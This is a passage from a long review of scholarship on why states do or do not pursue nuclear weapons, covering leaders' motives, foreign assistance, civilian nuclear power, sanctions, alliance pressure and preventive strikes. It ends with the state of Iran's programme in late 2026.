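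His main example of the earlier attitude is France. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France started secret weapons research in December 1954, and the defence ministry agreed to fund a prototype in May 1955. Both decisions came before the Suez crisis of 1956, which the security explanation treats as decisive. On that explanation, France feared the Soviet Union and doubted American protection, and the matter was settled when American and Soviet pressure forced France and Britain to withdraw from Egypt. However, Britain already had the bomb in 1956 and still had to withdraw. Several other European states that could have built a bomb, including West Germany, Italy and Sweden, faced a comparable Soviet threat and didn't build one.

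Sagan thinks French leaders wanted the bomb mainly because it would show that France was still a great power after its wartime defeat and the loss of its empire. The country's 1951 five-year plan aimed to ensure that France would "still be an important country" in ten years. Charles de Gaulle told President Eisenhower in 1959 that France would be unworthy of itself without a role in the world, and that this was partly why it was arming itself with atomic weapons. When a strategist sent him a book on nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France. During the Berlin and Cuban crises, he was confident that the Soviet Union wouldn't attack Western Europe.

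Most of this evidence comes from de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, when the programme was more than three years old. Both Suez and his return came too late to explain the decisions of 1954 and 1955. His remarks also mix status with security, since he wanted a bomb to give France an independent defence. The comparison with France's neighbours is better evidence against a simple security model, but Debs and Monteiro can explain it, because they think France had aims abroad that its American ally didn't share.

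Ukraine is Sagan's example of the later attitude. It became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Public support for keeping them rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993. Yet parliament voted in November 1994 to join the NPT, and the last weapons were removed in June 1996. Sagan credits the treaty with this decision. He thinks that a nuclear Ukraine would have resembled France or China if the treaty hadn't existed, but that under the treaty it would have joined the company of North Korea and Iraq. He acknowledges that Western governments also applied economic pressure and helped to pay for dismantling the weapons. Ukraine had also never had operational control of the weapons, which made giving them up easier than it looks.

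### Fear and pride

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Hymans objects that the motives Sagan proposes are too common. Most states that could build a bomb have a nuclear power in their region, would like more prestige and have scientists who would profit from a programme. If any of these were enough, Germany, Japan and Sweden would have the bomb. Hymans thinks most leaders don't want one, and he tries to explain the few who do.

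Hymans argues that nobody can weigh all the uncertain consequences of building the bomb. In 1965 the political scientist Stephen Cohen listed 34 arguments about it that he had heard among the Indian elite, who disagreed about whether it would deter an attack or invite one, whether it was cheap, whether it would bring prestige, and what Nehru, India's first prime minister, would have wanted. Hymans concludes that leaders fall back on their idea of what their nation is, and he thinks most are too unsure to take such a drastic step. The exceptions are "oppositional nationalists", who see their nation as naturally at odds with a foreign enemy and also as that enemy's equal or better. Fear of the enemy and pride in the nation together make these leaders feel that the nation must have the bomb.

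This theory predicts that leaders of the same country who face the same enemy will disagree about whether to build the bomb. Every Australian prime minister from Robert Menzies to William McMahon feared Asian communism, according to Hymans, but only John Gorton pushed hard for a bomb. Hymans also found that the bomb's supporters and opponents in France feared Germany about equally up to the mid-1950s, but the supporters were more confident that France could stand up to Germany alone.

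These beliefs are hard to measure independently of the decision they are supposed to explain. If a researcher calls Gorton proud because he wanted a bomb, that pride cannot then explain why he wanted one. Hymans therefore measured leaders' beliefs by counting the ways they talked about their nation and others in political speeches.

His account of the research also shows that he built part of the theory from his cases. At first he expected fear and hatred of an enemy to be enough. The Australian evidence contradicted this, so he added pride and sorted the Australian prime ministers again. Australia is therefore not an independent test of the theory. India and Argentina are fairer tests because he did his research there afterwards. He later measured all the leaders again under simpler rules, knowing by then what each had decided, though he reports that most of the changes were minor. Speeches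 can also mislead, because a leader who has secretly decided to acquire the bomb may exaggerate the threat from an enemy to prepare the public. Speeches from before a leader took office would be safer evidence.

### Dictators and former rebels

Two larger studies use traits that researchers can code without interpreting speeches. Earlier statistical work, including Jo and Gartzke's, had found little difference between democracies and dictatorships. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argue that this comparison hides a difference among dictators. Some need the consent of a party or a military junta. A "personalist" dictator controls appointments, policy and the security forces himself, so few people can object to the cost of a bomb. He also has more reason to want one, because he fears foreign intervention but a strong army might overthrow him. A nuclear programme lets him build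 military power in the hands of scientists, who are much less likely to stage a coup.

In the 2012 draft of the article, Way and Weeks classify regimes up to 1999 with eight questions, such as whether the ruling committee merely approves what the leader wants. Stalin and Mao count as personalist, but Khrushchev does not. Between 1946 and 2009, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 per cent of their years, compared with 2.1 per cent for all other regimes. With Jo and Gartzke's programme dates, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7 per cent. After adjusting for the number of neighbouring states, national resources and wealth, Way and Weeks find that the odds of pursuit are about five or six times as high under a personalist dictator, depending on the set of programme dates.

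Counting the years a programme runs exaggerates the difference between regimes if personalist dictators, who often manage scientists badly, take longer to finish. Way and Weeks therefore also looked only at when programmes began. In one version of this test, a personalist regime was about two and a half times as likely as another regime to start a programme in a given year. However, they had only 15 or 17 starts to study, and some versions of the result are not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

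In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013 manuscript, published 2015) study what leaders did before they came to power, using data on 1,322 leaders between 1945 and 2000. They define a former rebel as anyone who had taken part in a violent or nonviolent effort to overthrow a government, including resistance to a foreign occupier. They expect former rebels to prize independence, distrust allies' promises and tolerate risk. Mao, for example, complained in 1958 that other countries would not take China's views seriously while it had no bomb.

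In Fuhrmann and Horowitz's main model, a former rebel has nearly a 25 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against about 4 per cent for a similar leader without that past. This is a roughly eightfold rise in the odds. Both percentages are high because they describe leaders who have just taken office, when the model finds a new programme most likely. In their summary of the published article, *Rebel With A Bomb* (2015), Fuhrmann and Horowitz say former rebels are five times more likely to pursue the bomb.

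### Whether threatened states choose such leaders

Former rebels are more likely to come to power in some countries than in others. A country that has just fought for its independence may choose a former fighter as its leader, but it might have wanted a bomb whoever led it. If so, the leader's past is only a sign of the danger that, on the security view, leads states to seek a bomb.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz try to rule this out in several ways. Their main model adjusts for recent civil wars, how democratic the state is and whether the leader seized power. When they compare only leaders of the same country, which removes the effect of anything about the country that stays constant, they estimate a roughly tenfold difference in the odds. But this test drops every country that never pursued the bomb, leaving 621 of 6,949 observations. The size of the difference is uncertain, but it remains in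 two other tests, at about sixfold among leaders who took office by regular means and about fourfold when each leader counts only once.

These tests cannot fully account for a sudden danger that both brings a rebel to power and makes the country want a bomb. In their main model, Fuhrmann and Horowitz measure danger by a country's number of neighbours, which rarely changes. They chose this measure over military disputes because former rebels start more of them, so adjusting for disputes could hide part of a leader's influence. They get similar results when they use disputes and long-standing rivalries instead. They also find that alliances with nuclear powers seem to restrain other leaders but not former rebels. This complicates the theory of Debs and Monteiro, in which a reliable ally removes the need for a bomb, because leaders may disagree about whether the same ally is reliable.

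The coding fits some important cases badly. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who launched Pakistan's programme, does not count as a former rebel. In India, Shastri counts as the former rebel who started the programme, although he opposed a bomb and agreed only to a compromise. Indira Gandhi, who approved the test, does not count as a former rebel. All seven French leaders who pursued the bomb between 1954 and 1959 count as rebels, so the measure cannot separate the bomb's supporters from its opponents in that generation, a distinction Hymans tries to draw. But the overall result holds when France is excluded.

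The two statistical studies also overlap, because some former rebels became personalist dictators. When Fuhrmann and Horowitz include both traits in one model, rebel experience still multiplies the odds by about seven. Personalist rule multiplies them by about three, but that estimate falls just short of the usual level of statistical significance. Their models support Solingen's argument only weakly. States that trade more seem somewhat less likely to pursue the bomb, but the result varies between models, and trade is a crude measure of who keeps a leader in office.

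Ellen Park (2023) studied 1,400 leaders in *Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?* and also concludes that personality and experience drive decisions about pursuing nuclear weapons. Taku Yukawa finds that leaders who had studied in Western countries were generally less likely to pursue them. Selection is a problem here too, since countries friendly to the West probably send more of their future leaders to study there.

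Even if rebel experience makes leaders want the bomb, it is a poor predictor of whether any one leader will pursue it. Former rebels were in power for about 36 per cent of the time that Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied, while leaders of all kinds were pursuing the bomb for only about 3 per cent of it. So even if former rebels were the only leaders who pursued the bomb, they spent more than nine-tenths of their time in office not pursuing it.

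## The view that technical capacity and foreign help decide

A leader who wants the bomb may be unable to build it. Some political scientists think differences in this ability explain more of the historical record than differences in motive do. They study the supply side of proliferation, meaning a country's own industry and the materials, plants and training it gets from abroad. In their view, most governments could find some use for a nuclear weapon, so the countries that end up with one are mainly those that can make it. Capacity may also create the desire, because a government that already has reactors, trained engineers and a nuclear agency needs less provocation to start a weapons programme than one starting from nothing.

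### What suppliers gave and what recipients did with it

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance, the most dangerous kind of help. A state receives it when another state helps it design or build a weapon, gives it a significant quantity of weapon-grade material, or helps it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He excludes help with missiles, uranium mining and ordinary reactors.

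He gives four reasons why such help should matter. The recipient can use a proven design instead of inventing its own. Visiting technicians bring tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice that documents do not convey. Importing a plant can cost less than developing one, especially as some suppliers have charged little or nothing. Importing is also quick, so the recipient may be close to a bomb before its opponents have organised pressure against it.

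Israel is his clearest example. In 1958 its nuclear programme consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. By 1965 France had built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, given it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. The United States opposed an Israeli bomb but had few ways left to stop it by the time its intelligence agencies understood how far the project had got.

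Between 1958 and 1960, the Soviet Union supplied China with key components for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a reprocessing plant at Jiuquan, and it trained Chinese technicians. It promised a prototype bomb but never sent one, and it recalled its advisers in 1960. China had to finish the plants and design the weapon on its own, and it tested a uranium bomb in 1964.

China then became a supplier itself. According to Kroenig, between 1981 and 1986 it gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working.

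Pakistan in turn supplied others. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had built up its enrichment programme using centrifuge designs he stole in the Netherlands, ran a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002. The sales did less for these customers than French help did for Israel. Libya bought enrichment equipment and a weapon design, but gave up its programme in 2003 without ever getting an enrichment plant running. Iran learned to enrich uranium, and American intelligence judged in 2007 that it might be able to produce a weapon as early as 2009. It has not built one, which suggests that more than a lack of technology has held it back.

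North Korea did build a bomb, but Khan probably contributed little to the first one, which used plutonium. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) reports that North Korea had secretly started building its plutonium reactor by 1980. In 1992 the IAEA concluded that the country had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Kroenig dates the first Pakistani help to 1997.

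### Twelve recipients, four bombs

Kroenig lists twelve countries that received sensitive assistance between 1945 and 2000. The last column below brings the outcomes up to date.

| Recipient | Supplier and first year of help | Help received | Built a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Soviet Union, 1958 | Reprocessing, enrichment | Yes |
| Israel | France, 1959 | Reprocessing, weapon design | Yes |
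| Japan | France, 1971 | Reprocessing | No |
| Pakistan | France and later China, 1974 | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | Yes |
| Taiwan | France, 1975 | Reprocessing | No |
| Iraq | Italy, 1976 | Reprocessing | No |
| Brazil | West Germany, 1979 | Reprocessing, enrichment | No |
| Egypt | France, 1980 | Reprocessing | No |
| Iran | China and Pakistan, 1984 | Reprocessing, enrichment | No |
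| Algeria | China, 1986 | Reprocessing | No |
| Libya | Pakistan, 1997 | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | No |
| North Korea | Pakistan, 1997 | Reprocessing, enrichment | Yes |

Eight of the twelve recipients of sensitive assistance have no bomb, and six other states built one without any help that Kroenig counts as sensitive. So this assistance is neither necessary nor sufficient, but it could still improve a country's chances a good deal.

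To measure this, Kroenig followed 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the chance that a country without the bomb will acquire it in a given year. He adjusted for wealth, industry, rivalries, nuclear-armed allies, type of government and trade. The model gives sensitive assistance a coefficient of 2.093, which converts to a multiplier:

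e^2.093 ≈ 8.1

A country that has received help is therefore about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year as a similar country that has not. The coefficient's standard error is 0.641, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about twice as likely to about 28 times. Industrial capacity multiplies the likelihood by even more, about 31. Kroenig counts a country as having industrial capacity if it makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity.

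These estimates rest on very few cases. Nine countries acquired the bomb in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig gets the same result when he drops any one of the three, but the result is no longer statistically significant when he drops any two.

The effect of the help is also hard to separate from the effect of wanting a bomb. Governments that have already decided to build one look for suppliers, so recipients would succeed more often than other countries even if the help were useless. Kroenig tried to deal with this by comparing recipients with similar countries that got no help, and the multiplier rose to about thirteen. But he matched the countries on things like wealth, rivalries and alliances, not on whether their governments wanted a bomb. His separate analysis of the 18 countries that had weapons programmes is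 a better check, and it gives a lower multiplier of about four, which is still large.

Kroenig concludes that scholars should pay less attention to which states want nuclear weapons and more to which states can produce them, but his own estimates don't support this very well. In the model that gives the eightfold figure for assistance, having a long-standing rival multiplies the chance of acquiring the bomb by about eleven, and a defence pact with a nuclear power cuts it by more than four-fifths. Both effects are large, although the estimates are less certain than the one for assistance.

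Motives also help to explain why some recipients never built a bomb. Japan had no weapons programme when France helped it with reprocessing. Kroenig lists France as helping Egypt from 1980, but by Monteiro and Debs's dates, Egypt's weapons programme had ended thirteen years earlier. His listing also seems to conflict with his account of Egypt as a country that wanted the bomb but could not find a supplier, since the Soviet Union and China both turned it down from the 1960s on.

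### Why suppliers help

In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), Kroenig argues that helping another country towards a nuclear weapon is riskier for powerful states than for weak ones. A powerful state can threaten or invade weaker ones, and it loses much of that freedom when one of them gets the bomb. A state that could never have used force against the recipient loses less. Kroenig finds that states are more likely to provide sensitive assistance when they are weak relative to the recipient, when they share an enemy with it, and when they are less vulnerable to pressure from the superpowers. He finds no support for the idea that suppliers help for the money.

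Chinese aid to Pakistan fits this well, since both countries had fought wars with India. The Soviet Union helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. Khan's network is harder to fit, because its customers paid. Kroenig still counts its sales as state assistance, citing evidence that Pakistani heads of state and army chiefs supported them.

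### Civilian help

Matthew Fuhrmann thinks that even help most governments consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raises the risk that a country will seek or build nuclear weapons. For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he compiled more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He finds that countries receiving such help are more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they also face security threats.

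Fuhrmann argues in his dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), that civilian nuclear help leaves a country with a nuclear bureaucracy and a body of experts, which make a weapons programme more feasible and perhaps more tempting. India's 1974 device used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use. The United States gave Iran a research reactor while the two were allies. According to Fuhrmann's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran used fuel pellets irradiated in that reactor for secret reprocessing experiments between 1988 and 1992.

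Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical aid for the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. According to Miller's summary, countries that received this aid were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA also inspects countries to detect weapons programmes, so if the aid is partly responsible, the agency has made some of those programmes easier.

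But a government planning a bomb has good reason to ask for this kind of aid, and for civilian agreements generally. In his dissertation, Fuhrmann finds that states already pursuing nuclear weapons are more likely than others to receive civilian nuclear technology. Some of the link between civilian help and weapons may therefore arise because weapons programmes lead states to seek help.

Kroenig also found that countries that received foreign help with a research or power reactor were less likely to acquire the bomb, which is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's result. The finding was statistically significant in some versions of his test. He suggests that some countries may have been willing to give up the option of a bomb in exchange for help with peaceful technology, as the NPT was designed to encourage.

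### Why power programmes seldom lead to bombs

Sagan's 2011 review, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, still found no robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear power affects the spread of weapons. Miller addressed this question by studying countries that had a power reactor operating or under construction.

He lists 28 countries that had a nuclear energy programme at some point by 2009 and never pursued the bomb. Only five countries started building power reactors before they pursued weapons: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina had a reactor running before it pursued weapons, and Hymans thinks Argentina never wanted a bomb.

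Miller compared how often countries with and without nuclear power programmes began pursuing nuclear weapons from 1954 to 2000. The result depends on when a power programme begins, as the table shows. Miller gives the rates, from which the number of new weapons programmes can be calculated.

| Country's situation in a given year | Years observed | New weapons programmes | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
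| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with nuclear power programmes look more than twice as likely as others to start a weapons programme, if reactors under construction are counted. But these countries also tend to be richer and more industrialised. After adjusting for that, Miller estimates that their odds are 40 per cent higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven. Miller acknowledges that he cannot rule out a moderate effect of power programmes with only fifteen new weapons programmes to study, but a large one looks unlikely.

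Nuclear power programmes don't seem to help countries finish a bomb either. Among countries that pursued weapons after 1954, four of the nine with a power programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one.

Miller thinks power programmes make a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build, partly because they attract attention. They involve large, visible sites, regular purchases from foreign firms and usually international inspectors. Miller examined sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of fifteen countries that were pursuing weapons. The analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of assessments when the country had a power programme and in 52 per cent when it did not. But they weren't much more accurate about countries with power programmes, because they overestimated those countries' progress about half the time. For a government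 hoping to avoid pressure, an overestimate may be just as bad as an accurate estimate. The United States imposed sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which a country pursued weapons alongside a power programme, and in 9 per cent of the years in which a country did so without one. These figures fit Miller's explanation, although governments choose which assessments to declassify and may keep their worst mistakes secret.

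The other reason is that a country with a power programme has more to lose. When Miller wrote, only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about their nuclear programme, most said that Taiwan had to accept them, because it expected to get half its electricity from nuclear power and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had planned to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product of its energy programme. By the early 1960s its engineers had decided that reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense, but these came with American inspections.

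Miller admits that Taiwan and Sweden are easy cases for his argument, because they were friendly to the United States and had reason to listen to it. South Africa was less exposed to pressure. It used its energy programme to justify the enrichment plant that later made its bomb material. Its leaders also doubted that giving up the bomb would end the sanctions against it, because those were also about apartheid.

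### How both sides can be right

Miller and Fuhrmann reach different conclusions partly because they classify the same countries differently. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which pursued the bomb according to the dataset Miller uses. Fuhrmann counts these five as countries that received civilian help, while Miller counts them as countries without a power programme. The five cases can therefore strengthen the link Fuhrmann finds between civilian help and pursuit of the bomb, while weakening the link Miller looks for between power programmes and pursuit.

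Kroenig's result is compatible with Miller's too, because Kroenig counts help with enrichment and reprocessing plants but not with reactors. Miller agrees that these plants attract especially harsh scrutiny. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly succeeded in blocking exports of them to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or in attaching stricter safeguards. A reprocessing plant may therefore bring a country much closer to a bomb, even if reactors that depend on foreign fuel restrain it.

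### Centrifuges without foreign help

Export controls can work only if countries need what the exporters refuse to sell. Scott Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that many do not. As Miller summarises his argument, a country with fairly modest technical skills could build and run its own gas centrifuges and make highly enriched uranium without a reactor or an energy programme, and outsiders could detect almost no sign of the work. Most of the countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so without anyone noticing. If Kemp is right, many countries without the bomb could have built one, so their reasons for not wanting it matter more than export controls.

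His argument also challenges the supply-side view. If dozens of states can obtain the hardest ingredient, capacity cannot explain why only ten have built a bomb.

Critics usually reply that centrifuges are harder to run than they look. Kroenig points to Iraq, which spent many billions of dollars between 1981 and 1991 on several enrichment methods, including centrifuges, and failed with most of them. Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, argues that even countries with foreign help will struggle without the tacit knowledge that comes from long experience. Kemp's evidence on secrecy comes from countries that succeeded in developing centrifuges, so it cannot show how many others would fail if they tried.

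But Iraq supports Kemp in one respect. American analysts were looking for a large reactor, and in 1983 the CIA reported that it could not identify an Iraqi weapons programme. Inspectors dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, which other states had fought mainly for reasons other than the programme. Miller thinks Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the inspectors dismantled it.

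Tacit knowledge is hard to acquire, which slows a home-grown programme but also limits what a country can buy, as Libya found. Engineers who build their own machines learn how to fix them, so refusing to export equipment is unlikely to stop a patient and competent government for good. It can, however, delay a bomb by years. Miller thinks such delays are valuable because in the meantime a new leader may take over, the threat may fade, or other states may offer something better than a bomb.

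## The view that outside pressure holds states back

In 1963 President Kennedy warned of 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, and most experts were just as pessimistic. Carl Robichaud's essay in Asterisk cites a survey by the scholar Moeed Yusuf, which found that the overwhelming majority of forecasts made between 1949 and 1964 treated the further spread of the bomb as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to build the bomb had yet chosen not to. India's test in 1974 revived these fears. The CIA had expected only one new nuclear state between 1966 and 1976, but a year after the test it listed ten candidates. Since then only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired the bomb.

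Robichaud thinks policy explains part of the difference. After 1974 the United States renewed its promises to defend allies that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its bloc. Exporting countries drew up a list of nuclear goods that they would sell only under IAEA inspection. States that sought a bomb also faced the threat of sanctions and, in a few cases, of bombing. Some of these measures made a bomb more expensive, while others made it less useful.

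The failed forecasts don't show that these measures worked. Healey was generalising from three countries, and most forecasters assumed that a state able to build the bomb would do so. If that assumption was wrong, their forecasts would have failed even if nobody had tried to stop the spread. A state that wanted a bomb but stopped because of outside pressure would be much better evidence.

### The treaty as a conditional promise

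The NPT looked weak at first. France and China stayed out, as did several states with active weapons programmes, including India, Israel and South Africa. Membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975. In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow points out that most members comply, even though the treaty lacks many features of effective international institutions and analysts have repeatedly declared it close to collapse.

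Kaplow offers an explanation in an article of the same year, *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions*. Each member of the treaty is willing to go without the bomb only as long as the others do, but none can be sure what the others are doing in secret. Members therefore judge by the treaty's record of compliance. Years with few violations reassure them, while a run of violations makes them more likely to cheat. Kaplow tested this on weapons programmes between 1968 and 2010 and found that members were more likely to pursue the bomb when there had been more violations in recent years.

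Violations could cluster for other reasons. Iran, Libya and North Korea all bought from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network within about fifteen years, so a single supplier may have tempted several members at once. Statistical estimates of the treaty's effect are also disputed, because states that don't want the bomb are the most willing to sign. But Kaplow's explanation fits the behaviour of some regions. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined the Treaty of Tlatelolco, a 1967 agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of the region. Such a treaty lets neighbours show each other that they are not racing for a bomb, and a state that believes its neighbours has more reason to refrain.

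### Sanctions that deter in advance

American sanctions have a poor record against programmes already under way. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990, by which time Pakistan could build a bomb. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building one either.

Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that this record is misleading because governments consider the likely punishment before they start a programme. A government that depends heavily on American trade, aid or protection, and believes the threat, never starts one. As a result, most of the governments that do start have little to lose from sanctions.

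Suppose ten states want nuclear weapons and seven of them depend on the United States. A credible threat of sanctions keeps those seven from starting a weapons program. The other three start programs and continue them even after the United States imposes sanctions. Anyone who counts only imposed sanctions will find three failures and no successes, even though the threat stopped seven states.

This argument could be used to explain away any failure, because states that were deterred from ever starting leave little evidence of it. Miller makes it testable by looking at timing. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology outside international inspection. If he is right, states that depended on the United States should then have become less likely to start programmes, while other states should have changed less. He finds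 this pattern in data from 1950 to 2000. The later programmes of Iran, North Korea and Syria fit it well, because none of these governments had much American support to lose. Brazil fits less well, because some datasets date its programme from 1978.

The timing helps to rule out the idea that America's friends simply felt safe, because many of them had depended on American protection since the 1950s. But it cannot separate the effect of the sanctions laws from that of other changes after India's test, such as exporters tightening their rules and dozens of countries joining the NPT. There were also very few new programmes to count.

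### Threatening to abandon an ally

An ally that doubts its security guarantee may want a bomb of its own. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy argues that protectors respond by threatening to withdraw their protection if the ally builds a bomb and promising to continue it if the ally does not. For this to work, the ally must depend on the protector for its defence and believe that giving up the bomb will keep the protection in place.

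West Germany is Gerzhoy's main case. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on German soil, which left open making them elsewhere. In 1957 and 1958 his government negotiated with France and Italy about producing them jointly, until de Gaulle ended the project. Gerzhoy argues that West German leaders kept trying to preserve a nuclear option through the 1960s and gave way because American officials linked the troops defending the country to its nuclear choices. On this account, West Germany wanted to rely less on the United States than the United States would allow.

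West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969, weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, and his predecessors had hesitated over the treaty. American pressure can explain why West Germany had no bomb by then, but the change of government probably better explains when it signed.

The order of events in South Korea makes the effect of pressure easier to see. President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme after the United States announced in 1970 that it would withdraw about 20,000 troops. He also arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials discovered the programme after India's test and warned Seoul that it was risking finance for its power reactors and, eventually, its whole relationship with the United States. South Korea cancelled the French plant in January 1976. Debs and Monteiro emphasise the stronger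 American guarantee that accompanied these threats. The effects of the threats and the guarantee are hard to separate because Washington used them together, as Gerzhoy's theory predicts.

In the same year, Taiwan also promised to stop, but it broke that promise. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States with evidence that the work was continuing. Washington then made Taiwan close its largest research reactor. Taiwan still faced a nuclear-armed China and still had the engineers, so a fading threat or a lack of skill cannot easily explain why it stopped. The episode also shows that this kind of pressure depends heavily on good intelligence.

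### What bombing did to Iraq and Syria

A preventive strike can destroy equipment that took years to build. Debs and Monteiro argue that the fear of a strike may discourage a government from starting a weapons program. But a strike can also give a government a stronger reason to want a bomb and to hide its next attempt.

In June 1981, Israel destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq did not yet have a dedicated weapons programme. Some of its officials were interested in a bomb, but French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made it hard to use the reactor for one. After the attack, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme based on enriching uranium. This route was slower and harder, but by Miller's estimate Iraq was only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the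 programme.

If she is right, the strike delayed one route to a bomb and prompted a determined effort to find another. Defenders of the attack can reply that without it, Iraq might have had plutonium by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. That is possible, but Iraq would first have had to deceive or expel the people watching the reactor.

Syria responded differently. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the eastern desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. American officials said North Korea had helped to build it. Syria cleared the site, denied that the building had been a reactor and is not known to have built another. Iraq had been able to start again with oil money and thousands of trained people. Syria had relied on foreign help for one large facility, and a civil war began there in 2011. A strike seems more likely to end a programme when the target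 cannot replace what it has lost.

### Iran after two rounds of strikes

Iran had far more to rebuild with than Syria did. Under a 2015 agreement with the major powers, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent in return for sanctions relief, and the IAEA gained extra powers to monitor Iranian centrifuges. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran then raised enrichment to 60 per cent. No other country has enriched uranium to that level without producing nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, a Reuters report from October 2026. The IAEA nevertheless said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme when the bombing began.

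On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The second war began on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on its first day. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports a ceasefire in April, a preliminary agreement in June, and nuclear talks that missed their August deadline. Fighting resumed in July. By November it had largely stopped again, but an American naval blockade continued and there was no settlement.

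The table shows what outsiders know about the programme. The uranium totals come from the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, as described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The claim about Pickaxe Mountain, a deep tunnel site near Natanz, comes from Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026).

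| Item | Before the June 2025 strikes | What is known in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg | Unverified; in March the IAEA believed that a bit more than 200 kg was in tunnels at Isfahan and some was at Natanz |
| Uranium enriched to lower levels | 8,599.6 kg | Unverified |
| Above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz | Operating | Destroyed |
| Underground plants at Natanz and Fordow | Operating | At least badly damaged; probably out of action |
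| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June 2025 | Never inspected; exact location and contents unknown |
| Centrifuges | Total number unknown | Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands to Pickaxe Mountain; unconfirmed |

The strikes clearly reduced what Iran can produce. Even Israel does not allege that Iran is enriching uranium now. Asharq Al-Awsat also reports that Rafael Grossi of the IAEA said in October that there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the bombed sites. But the missing stock of 60 per cent uranium matters more than the destroyed plants for reaching weapon grade, because Iran would need relatively few centrifuges to finish enriching it if a large part survived.

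Inspectors have also lost most of their access to the programme. Before June 2025 they visited Iranian facilities almost every day. They returned to some undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025, but Iran cancelled that arrangement in November, after European governments had brought back UN sanctions. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors saw only the Bushehr power plant in the three months before the IAEA board's latest meeting. The agency now says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. It lacks the information to tell, and has not found that Iran has done so. In September the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

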